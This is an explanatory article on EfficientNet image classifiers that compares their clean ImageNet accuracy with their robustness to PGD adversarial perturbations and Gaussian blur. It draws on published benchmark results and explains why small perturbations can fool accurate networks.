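# Clean accuracy against robustness to PGD attacks and Gaussian blur in EfficientNet-style image classifiers

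## What are EfficientNets, and how are clean accuracy, PGD and Gaussian blur measured?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. EfficientNets are a family of classifiers in eight sizes, from B0 to B7, that two Google researchers introduced in 2019. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) reported that the largest, B7, correctly labelled 84.3% of the test photographs in ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, which has 1,000 object categories. The previous record holder had the same score but used 557 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 66 million for B7.

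The 84.3% figure is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images for which the model's top-ranked label is correct. It doesn't measure accuracy on altered images, and EfficientNets can misclassify altered images that a person would still recognise easily. An attacker can change the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, most often with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). Images can also be blurred without an attacker.

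The "test images" in most ImageNet papers are the benchmark's validation set. Tan and Le also submitted predictions for the 100,000 official test images, and validation and test accuracy differed by no more than 0.13 percentage points for any model.

### Inside an EfficientNet

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter (3×3 or 5×5 in EfficientNets), across an image and outputs the weighted sum of the values under it at each position. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and later layers have dozens or hundreds, each a map of where some learned pattern occurs. An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and all channels in one operation, which takes many multiplications. A depthwise-separable convolution needs fewer because it first runs a separate small filter over each channel, then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. With a 3×3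 filter, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, the ordinary version needs 73,728 multiplications per position and the separable version 8,768, about 8.4 times fewer. *MobileNetV2* (2018) gives a similar factor of 8 to 9 for its own 3×3 layers.

EfficientNet's repeating unit, MBConv, comes from the MobileNet line. A 1×1 convolution expands the number of channels (sixfold in most of B0), a depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, and a second 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels. Tan and Le added squeeze-and-excitation, introduced in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). It averages each channel over the whole picture, passes the averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight. In the notation of *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026), the weights are sigmoid(Θ₂ · ReLU(Θ₁ ·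 z)), where z holds the averages, Θ₁ and Θ₂ are learned matrices, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1. Because each average covers the whole picture, a change in one corner can rescale a channel everywhere else.

The block's remaining parts are the SiLU activation and batch normalisation. SiLU, x · sigmoid(x), is a smooth function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and sends large negative ones towards zero. During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored averages from the training images, and these don't change with the input.

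B0 stacks sixteen of these blocks in seven stages, while the map shrinks from 224×224 positions to 7×7. An automated search chose the layout by maximising accuracy × (FLOPs/T)^−0.07, where FLOPs counts arithmetic operations and T is a target of 400 million. The score does not measure performance on attacked or blurred images. Training used AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of alterations to the training images, but no attacked images, so it counts as standard training.

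### Compound scaling

Designers had mostly enlarged networks in one dimension at a time: more layers (depth), more channels per layer (width), or larger input images (resolution). Tan and Le found that each of these gives diminishing returns on its own, and enlarged all three together under a single number φ:

depth d = α^φ, width w = β^φ, resolution r = γ^φ

with α·β²·γ² ≈ 2 and α, β, γ ≥ 1

The squares in the constraint reflect how computation grows. Doubling the number of layers doubles the computation, while doubling the channels quadruples it because each layer's input and output both grow. Doubling the side of the image also quadruples the computation, because there are four times as many positions. Each unit increase in φ therefore roughly doubles the total. A small search on B0 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, whose product in the constraint is 1.92. At φ = 1, the rule gives 20%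 more layers, 10% more channels and an image side of 224 × 1.15 ≈ 258 pixels.

Scaling B0's depth, width and resolution together improved accuracy more than scaling any one of them alone. At about 1.8 billion operations, Tan and Le got 81.1% accuracy with this compound scaling, compared with 79.0% when they increased only depth and 78.9% when they increased only width. Increasing only resolution gave 79.1%, with slightly more computation.

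| Model | Parameters (millions) | Input size (pixels) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5.3 | 224×224 | 77.1% |
| B1 | 7.8 | 240×240 | 79.1% |
| B2 | 9.2 | 260×260 | 80.1% |
| B3 | 12 | 300×300 | 81.6% |
| B4 | 19 | 380×380 | 82.9% |
| B5 | 30 | 456×456 | 83.6% |
| B6 | 43 | 528×528 | 84.0% |
| B7 | 66 | 600×600 | 84.3% |

The parameter counts and accuracies are from the 2019 paper, and the input sizes above B0 are the defaults in the code that Google released with it. From B0 to B7, computation grows about 95-fold and clean accuracy rises by 7.2 points, with only 0.7 of that gain coming from B5 to B7. Larger EfficientNets are deeper and wider, take bigger images, and train with stronger dropout (randomly switching off units to reduce overfitting). If B7 is more or less robust than B0, the comparison alone cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

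Two years later, *EfficientNetV2* (Tan and Le, 2021) redesigned the family for faster training. Depthwise convolutions need little arithmetic but run inefficiently on modern chips, especially in the early layers. Fused-MBConv replaces MBConv's expansion and depthwise filter with one ordinary 3×3 convolution. Using it in the early stages of B4 raised throughput from 262 to 362 images per second on each TPU core (TPUs are Google's AI chips) and accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1%. Using it in every stage increased the parameter count from 19 to 132 million, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. EfficientNetV2 therefore mixes MBConv and Fused-MBConv in proportions found by another automated search.

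EfficientNetV2, from 2021, uses smaller filters and less expansion than the 2019 EfficientNets, adds extra layers mainly to the later stages, and caps the input at 480 pixels. Training starts with small images and weak augmentation, and gradually increases both. The best version reached 85.7% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone, and 87.3% after pretraining on ImageNet21k, which is about ten times larger. Because both the network and its training changed so much, robustness results for the 2019 models may not hold for the 2021 ones.

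EfficientNetV2 is still used in applied work. *Deep Learning Approach for the Diagnosis of Pediatric Pneumonia* (2026) adapts its small version to children's chest X-rays, and *Detection Fire in Camera RGB-NIR* (2025) uses it to detect fires in camera images.

### PGD and the perturbation budget

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and may change. In the white-box threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel value affects its loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The L∞ budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change each pixel value, so an original image x and its altered version x′ must satisfy |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

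*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of defences, uses ε = 4/255 for ImageNet, or four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. It uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. Within either budget, an attack can change every input value at once, which means 150,528 values for B0 and 1,080,000 for B7.

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for any network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound. A weak attack misses some harmful perturbations, which makes the model look more robust than it is. A robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless without the name of the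 attack and the size of the budget.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the model's weights, y the correct label, and ∇L the gradient of the loss, which shows the direction to move each pixel value to raise it. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and changes each pixel by the full budget in a single step. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no attack within the budget could raise it more. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so a single step may not reach the highest loss the budget allows.

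PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With the gradient taken at the current image, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes it, the update is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where η is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one.

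If a pixel has a value of 120 and the budget is 4/255, the permitted range is 116 to 124. PGD usually starts at a random point in that range, such as 122. This example uses a step of 3, which is larger than usual, so that a step can leave the range and be projected back into it.

1. The gradient at this pixel is positive, so the step leads to 125. That lies outside the range, and the projection brings it back to 124.
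2. The other pixels have moved too, and the gradient, recomputed for the altered image, is now negative here. The step leads to 121, which is within the range and stands.

If the gradient at the original image was also positive, FGSM would have set this pixel to 124 and stopped.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which would make robustness to PGD a reasonable measure of robustness to all such attacks.

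In practice, plain PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size, which the evaluator has to guess, and to the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that nearly every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again and gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness. When a model appears robust only because the attack can't obtain useful gradients, the effect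 is called gradient masking.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, which starts at 2ε and halves when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between output scores, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. On all but two of more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack has become the usual test largely because it has no settings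 that an evaluator could tune badly.

The choice of loss still matters. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity used different parts of AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255, on the same adversarially trained networks (trained on attacked images). The networks were WideResNets, another convolutional design. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.28% under the cross-entropy version and 67.29% under the version that aims at specific wrong labels. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, it was 37.43% and 31.28%. A six-point difference between two defences tested with different attacks could therefore come entirely from the attacks.

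Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. One CIFAR-10 model had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues cut that to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. They had noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was beating the gradient-based attacks, a common symptom of gradient masking. An attack designed around a particular defence like this is called an adaptive attack, and it tests unusual defences more reliably than AutoAttack.

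### Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C and mCE

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weight of a neighbour u pixels across and v pixels down is

G(u, v) = (1 / (2πσ²)) · exp(−(u² + v²) / (2σ²))

and σ, in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. Consider a white line one pixel wide on a black background. With σ = 1 its brightness falls from 255 to about 102, and the pixels on either side rise from 0 to about 62. With σ = 3 the line itself drops to about 34. These changes are far larger than the four levels of a typical PGD budget, so a guarantee within 4/255 does not cover them. On an even patch of sky, on the other hand, the same filter changes almost nothing. The picture alone determines what blur does to it, while a PGD perturbation depends on the model under attack.

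Because σ is measured in pixels, σ = 2 removes more of the detail in B0's 224-pixel input than in B7's 600-pixel input. How B0 compares with B7 under blur therefore depends on whether the experimenter blurs the image before or after resizing it.

The usual benchmark for such damage is ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied fifteen kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each kind has five levels of severity, from barely visible to extreme. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test models on damage that was not in their training data.

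Gaussian blur is one of four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C, along with speckle noise, spatter and saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply these so that developers can tune a model without using the main test. The main test has fifteen other corruptions, including four blurs: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. A published ImageNet-C score is thus only indirect evidence about Gaussian blur.

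That score is normally the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption, add the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mCE is the average of the fifteen CEs, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scores 76.7, with 75 on defocus blur and 89 on frosted glass. The 75 means that ResNet-50 makes three errors on defocused images for every four that AlexNet makes, not that it misclassifies 75% of them.

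A model's good mCE may partly reflect high clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error first to measure only the decline in accuracy. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, meaning its accuracy falls slightly more than AlexNet's, though from a much higher start. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, so small differences in mCE between papers deserve little weight.

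Judging a model or a defence requires three numbers: clean accuracy, robust accuracy under a named attack and ε, and accuracy under Gaussian blur at a stated σ or severity. If a study reports only mCE or a result for one of the standard blurs, that figure has to substitute for Gaussian blur accuracy, with the reservations above.

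## How far does an unprotected EfficientNet fall under PGD and blur, and does size help?

Larger EfficientNets do better on blurred and otherwise corrupted images, roughly in proportion to their higher clean accuracy. Size helps very little against PGD. Accuracy averaged over four mild attacks stays between about 31% and 37% from B0 to B6. It is probably close to zero for every EfficientNet with standard training at 4/255, the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet.

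### One test for most of the family

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to test whether robustness to artificial alterations, such as blur and PGD, carries over to new photographs. The table gives its results for EfficientNets, except those trained with AdvProp, which uses attacked images.

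| Model | Clean | Corrupted | PGD | Clean (AutoAugment) | Corrupted (AutoAugment) | PGD (AutoAugment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 76.5% | 43.8% | 31.1% | 76.9% | 45.3% | 30.7% |
| B1 | 77.9% | 47.1% | 31.3% | 78.7% | 51.2% | 30.7% |
| B2 | 78.9% | 50.1% | 33.9% | 79.8% | 53.5% | 30.9% |
| B3 | 80.2% | 53.3% | 34.2% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 31.8% |
| B4 | 82.2% | 57.2% | 37.1% | 82.6% | 59.6% | 34.2% |
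| B5 | 83.1% | 60.3% | 35.2% | 83.6% | 62.3% | 32.4% |
| B6 | – | – | – | 84.1% | 63.4% | 34.3% |
| B7 | – | – | – | 84.3% | 62.8% | – |

The "corrupted" columns average accuracy over 38 conditions, each at five severities. Nine of the 38 are blurs, including two Gaussian blurs, one computed in memory and one taken from the ready-made ImageNet-C files. The paper's model table gives only the average, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from Gaussian blur.

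The "PGD" columns show accuracy averaged over four attacks of 100 steps each. Two attacks have L∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255. The other two have budgets of 0.1 and 0.5 on the L2 size of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The clean accuracies with AutoAugment are within about half a point of those Tan and Le published, so the models presumably ran at their default input sizes.

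### Blur and other corruptions

Without AutoAugment, accuracy on corrupted images rises from 53.3% for B3 to 60.3% for B5, while clean accuracy rises by only 2.9 points. Corruption lowers accuracy by 32.7 points for B0 and 22.8 points for B5, so the larger model appears more robust to it.

Larger EfficientNets seem to make fewer mistakes on corrupted images simply because they make fewer mistakes in general. B0 misclassifies 23.5% of clean images and 56.2% of corrupted ones, while B5 misclassifies 16.9% and 39.7%. Corruption multiplies the error rate by about 2.4 for both models and for the four sizes between them.

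Taori and colleagues devised a measure to separate these two things, which they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the clean accuracy of model f, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the altered or new images. β(acc₁) is the accuracy on those images expected of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. The estimate of β comes from a straight line fitted to 78 models with no special robustness training, after each accuracy p was converted to log(p / (1 − p)). The conversion stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy get 54% of corrupted images right, a model with the same clean accuracy that gets 60% right has an effective robustness of 6 points.

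A training method can raise effective robustness (ρ) while making a model less accurate on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when the method is applied to the same architecture. For adversarially trained ResNet-50s tested on neighbouring video frames, effective robustness averaged +4.3 points and relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. These models lost less accuracy between frames than their clean accuracy predicted, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the frames correctly.

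EfficientNets are not clearly more robust than other models with similar clean accuracy. B3, with 80.2% clean accuracy, gets 53.3% on corrupted images. Of three other convolutional networks within 0.2 points of B3 on clean images, SE-ResNeXt-101 gets 52.3% on corrupted images, Inception-v4 gets 55.5% and Inception-ResNet-v2 gets 56.9%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test photographs, the EfficientNets in the table have an effective robustness between −0.8 and +0.3 points.

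Changes in training can matter as much as size. B7 classifies 62.8% of corrupted images correctly with AutoAugment and 69.1% with RandAugment, a simpler scheme that picks its alterations at random. This 6.3-point gain is nearly as large as the one from B3 to B5. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two heavier forms of augmentation, reaches 58.3%, slightly better than B4 without AutoAugment, although B4's clean accuracy is more than six points higher. The ResNet-50's effective robustness to the ImageNet-C corruptions is 14.2 points.

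Robustness to artificial corruption does not reliably carry over to new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD.

Mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, also improves with size, by 10 points from B0 to B4 but only 1.3 more from B4 to B7. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, measured standard EfficientNets as baselines for AdvProp. The mCE was 70.7 for B0, 65.1 for B1, 64.1 for B2, 62.9 for B3 and 60.7 for B4. It rose to 62.3 for B5, then fell to 60.6 for B6 and 59.4 for B7. ResNet-50 scored 74.8.

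Image size may explain part of this stall. Xie and colleagues tested every model on 224×224 images, the size ImageNet-C's distortions were designed for. That is B0's default size, but B7 normally takes 600×600 images, and networks often lose accuracy at sizes they did not train on. Image size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because progress also slows in the testbed of Taori and colleagues, where accuracy on corrupted images with AutoAugment rises by 14.3 points from B0 to B4 and by 3.2 from B4 to B7. Clean accuracy levels off over the same range.

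None of these figures is for Gaussian blur alone. Since size helps against defocus and motion blur, it probably helps against Gaussian blur too, though the amount could differ.

### Mild PGD attacks

From B0 to B5, average accuracy under PGD rises by 4.1 points, while accuracy on corrupted images rises by 16.4. Accuracy under PGD is 34.2% for B3, 37.1% for B4 and 35.2% for B5. Taori and colleagues attacked most models on only about 5,000 images, a tenth of the test set, so a difference of one or two points may be chance.

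High clean accuracy doesn't help much against attacks elsewhere in the testbed either. A very large ResNeXt-101, pretrained on a billion Instagram images, has 85.4% clean accuracy but averages 24.1% under the four attacks, the same as AlexNet, which has 56.5% clean accuracy. EfficientNets do better under these attacks than most standard models. B0 averages 31.1%, compared with 21.2% for ResNet-50, which has almost the same clean accuracy.

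AutoAugment improves accuracy on corrupted images and seems to reduce it slightly under PGD. At each size from B0 to B5, it raises accuracy on corrupted images by 1.4 to 4.1 points and lowers average accuracy under PGD by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Some of these differences are within sampling error, but the direction is the same at all six sizes. In a separate benchmark, discussed below, two other kinds of augmentation similarly usually improved robustness to natural alterations and reduced it against the strongest of several attacks.

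### Why the PGD average looks too good

Even with an average accuracy of 35%, the model may not withstand any of the four attacks well enough to be useful. If its accuracy were 75%, 45%, 20% and 0% under the four attacks, the average would be 35%, but an attacker free to choose the strongest would succeed every time. Taori and colleagues warn that their average is not a worst-case measure.

Three of the four budgets are also tiny. An L2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over B0's 150,528 input values, changes each value by a third of one brightness level, and one of 0.1 changes each by less than a tenth. The strongest L∞ attack allows 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget. High accuracy under the mildest attacks can keep the average high even if the model fails almost completely at 2/255.

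Results for other architectures suggest that this happens. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested models against a set of attacks at three strengths, with L∞ budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 and matching budgets for other norms. An image counted as a success only if the model classified it correctly before the attacks and after every one. ViT-B/16, a transformer (a design that compares patches of the image with one another), kept 22.3% of its initially correct images at the lowest strength, 0.06% at the middle strength and none at the highest. MLP-Mixer B/16, another non-convolutional design, fell from 19.9% to 0.1% and then to zero.

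### EfficientNets at 8/255

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested EfficientNets at a larger budget, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They wanted to know whether architecture alone can make a network robust, so they used models without adversarial training. Their ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked ones. Top-1 accuracy cannot be higher and is usually much lower.

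| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean, top-5 | PGD at 8/255, top-5 | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5.3 | 91.4% | 8.1% | 14.9 |
| B1 | 7.8 | 88.9% | 5.5% | 10.3 |
| B2 | 9.1 | 92.8% | 11.4% | 20.3 |
| B3 | 12.2 | 93.0% | 13.4% | 23.4 |
| B4 | 19.3 | 92.7% | 17.0% | 28.7 |
| B5 | 30.4 | 91.0% | 9.4% | 17.0 |
| B6 | 43.0 | 91.9% | 11.7% | 20.8 |
| B7 | 66.4 | 91.6% | 11.2% | 20.0 |
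| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 92.0% | 6.9% | 12.9 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.2 | 92.8% | 10.5% | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 92.9% | 4.7% | 8.9 |

The last column is the harmonic robustness score, which combines clean accuracy C and accuracy under attack A:

HRS = 2 · C · A / (C + A)

For B4, the harmonic mean is 2 × 92.73 × 16.99 / (92.73 + 16.99) = 28.7. It stays low if either number is low, whereas an ordinary mean, 54.9, would hide how poorly the model does under attack. Devaguptapu and colleagues also define a version that divides the score by the model's parameter count relative to the smallest model in its family. B0 has the best per-parameter score, 14.9, while B7 drops to 1.6, mainly because it has 12.5 times as many parameters.

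B4 beats the best hand-designed network, DenseNet-169, by 6.5 points under PGD. But B0, B1 and B5 do worse than DenseNet-169, and B1 also does worse than DenseNet-121, which is about the same size as B1. Even B4 has the right label among its first five guesses for only 17% of attacked images.

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that adding parameters helps up to roughly 20 million and hurts beyond that. The evidence for this limit is weak, because they too gave every model 224×224 images. B5, B6 and B7 have lower clean accuracy than B4 in this test, but higher clean accuracy at their default image sizes. The mismatch between training and test image sizes could also account for some of their extra losses under attack.

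AutoPGD is normally a stronger attack than plain PGD, but oddly it left more accuracy, at 29.6% for B4 and 25.6% for B0. This may be because accuracy was measured as top-5. AutoPGD stops attacking an image once the model's first choice is wrong, and skips images that the model already gets wrong. These images still count as correct if the right label is in second to fifth place. ResNet-18's clean top-5 accuracy is about 19 points higher than its clean top-1 accuracy, so the skipped images could account for most of the 21.7% left under AutoPGD. If so, its top-1 accuracy under AutoPGD was only a few per cent.

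### Is the design or the training responsible?

An automated search produced B0's layout, but such searches don't generally make networks robust. On CIFAR-10, Devaguptapu and colleagues compared five networks from other search methods with five hand-designed ones. The searched networks had accuracies of about 97% or 98% on clean images and 3.2% to 11.1% under PGD at 8/255. The hand-designed networks were less accurate on clean images, at 93% to 95%, but more accurate under attack, at 20.0% to 26.2%.

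They suggest that EfficientNets are different because of compound scaling. This can't explain the result for B0, the unscaled baseline, which still does better under PGD than every other network they tested on ImageNet except DenseNet-169.

Squeeze-and-excitation is another candidate. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, ResNet-50 averages 21.2% accuracy under the four mild attacks, and the version with squeeze-and-excitation averages 27.6%. The 101-layer and 152-layer ResNets also gain about six points with it. However, the networks with and without it may also differ in training. Nobody tuned the attacks to these networks, so some of the apparent gain could be gradient masking.

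Training differences weaken most comparisons between published models. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by training 49 architectures, including B0 to B4, for the same 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same basic augmentation, and by using the same optimiser for all the convolutional networks. Robustness still differed widely. For example, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 are both convolutional and have almost the same size and clean accuracy. Under PGD at 0.5/255, WideResNet-101-2 still classified 36.6% of its initially correct images correctly, compared with 23.7% for RepVGG-B3.

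With training matched in this way, no EfficientNet was among the five best models for clean accuracy, ImageNet-C or resistance to the combined attacks. Larger convolutional networks, such as ResNeXt-101, did best on ImageNet-C, and transformers did best under attack. B4 came first in a separate test that changed the software used to decode and resize images. EfficientNets' advantage over ResNets elsewhere may therefore depend partly on how Google trained them.

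### Larger inputs may cancel the benefit of size

In most of the families that Tang and colleagues tested, larger models were more robust to PGD. EfficientNets were an exception because larger models were less robust to L∞ attacks, although they were more robust to attacks limited by L2 or L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes).

The researchers suspected input size, which grows along with depth and width in this family. They tested this on networks sampled from three larger "supernets", two based on ResNet and one on MobileNetV3, a close relative of EfficientNet. With everything else fixed, networks with larger inputs were less robust to adversarial attack in all three. The effect on robustness to natural corruptions was unclear.

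The difference between the L∞ and L2 results is consistent with how the two budgets scale with input size. B4's input has 2.9 times as many values as B0's. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every value by the full amount, whereas an L2 budget limits the overall size of the change. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of 0.33 brightness levels per value in B0's input but only 0.19 in B4's.

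This could also explain why the average in Taori and colleagues' testbed is so flat. It combines two L∞ attacks with two L2 attacks, and opposite trends would largely cancel. When Devaguptapu and colleagues held the input at 224 pixels, robustness to an L∞ attack rose from B0 to B4, apart from a dip at B1. Extra depth and width may help a little, but the larger input may remove the benefit. EfficientNetV2 caps its input at 480 pixels, which might limit that loss, but none of these four studies tested it.

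## Why can a small PGD perturbation fool an accurate classifier?

Standard training chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. That average does not include copies of those images with pixels shifted by up to four brightness levels. A network can therefore classify nearly every photograph correctly and still misclassify a slightly altered copy of most of them. Ordinary test images rarely reveal this weakness, because hardly any of them happen to contain the small changes that cause the errors.

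*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts an experiment that shows the gap clearly on an artificial problem. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random samples. Yet its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, was an ellipsoid with most of its axes too short or too long, so it cut through one sphere or the other. This left misclassified points on the spheres that random sampling never hit, but that an attacker can search for by following the gradient.

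### Many small changes that add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

To lower the score s, an attacker moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by ε·|wᵢ|, and together they lower it by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. With B0's 150,528 input values, ε = 4/255 and an average |w| of 0.001, that comes to

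(4/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 2.4

Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, the total is typically

(4/255) × √150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

which is about 390 times smaller. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90%. The aligned change cuts that to less than 50%, and the random one moves it by less than a tenth of a point.

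*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* demonstrated this on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Aligned changes of about 64/255 per pixel raised the error to 99%. The changes had to be this large because the digits have only 784 pixels. Training on random noise gave almost no protection. A small neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits attacked with FGSM at the same budget, and two versions trained on equally large random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

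### From one score to a deep network

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but near any one image it behaves roughly as if it did. The gradient supplies the local weights, one slope per pixel value, in a single backward pass through the network. For small ε, the most that an L∞ attack can add to the loss is approximately

ε · Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|

This is the linear formula with slopes in place of weights. PGD recomputes the slopes after every step, so the changes stay aligned with them even though the network isn't linear.

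*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the vulnerability to networks being too linear, since designers favour activations such as ReLU that make training easier. This explanation is wrong if taken literally, because a ReLU network is exactly linear only within each of many small regions of pixel space, and a photograph and its FGSM counterpart would have to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

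A linear approximation can still be roughly right, because slopes can change often without changing much. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of protection and attacked them with PGD at about 1.3/255. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the average size of the slopes, regardless of the training method. At 4/255 the slopes can change more, so the approximation is probably less accurate.

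They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve clean accuracy by a few points, but it greatly enlarged the slopes, which made the networks much easier to attack.

### Does a larger input make it worse?

The sum above has one term per input value, and B7 has 1,080,000 input values, about seven times as many as B0. If the average weight stayed at 0.001, the shift in the worked example would grow from 2.4 to 16.9. If the average weight were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of input values, the shift would grow to 6.3. If it were inversely proportional to the number of input values, the shift would stay at 2.4.

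Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs, d. Designers usually start training from random weights with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps signals from exploding or fading as they pass through the layers. Adding d terms of that size gives √d. The researchers prove that this growth rate holds, to first order, for a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers connect. By this rule, the same attack would raise B7's loss 2.7 times as much as B0's.

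In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) had already objected to an earlier form of the argument. They point out that more pixels increase both the effect of the perturbation and the score it has to overcome. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had 2.7% error, and fooling each on 99% of the test digits took almost the same change per pixel.

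The two arguments can both be right because they concern different weights. Tanay and Griffin's classifier had weights that resembled an average 3 minus an average 7. Such weights line up with the digit, so the score and the perturbation's effect grow together. Random starting weights don't line up with anything in the image, so the pixels' contributions to the score largely cancel, while the attacker chooses changes that all push the score in the same direction.

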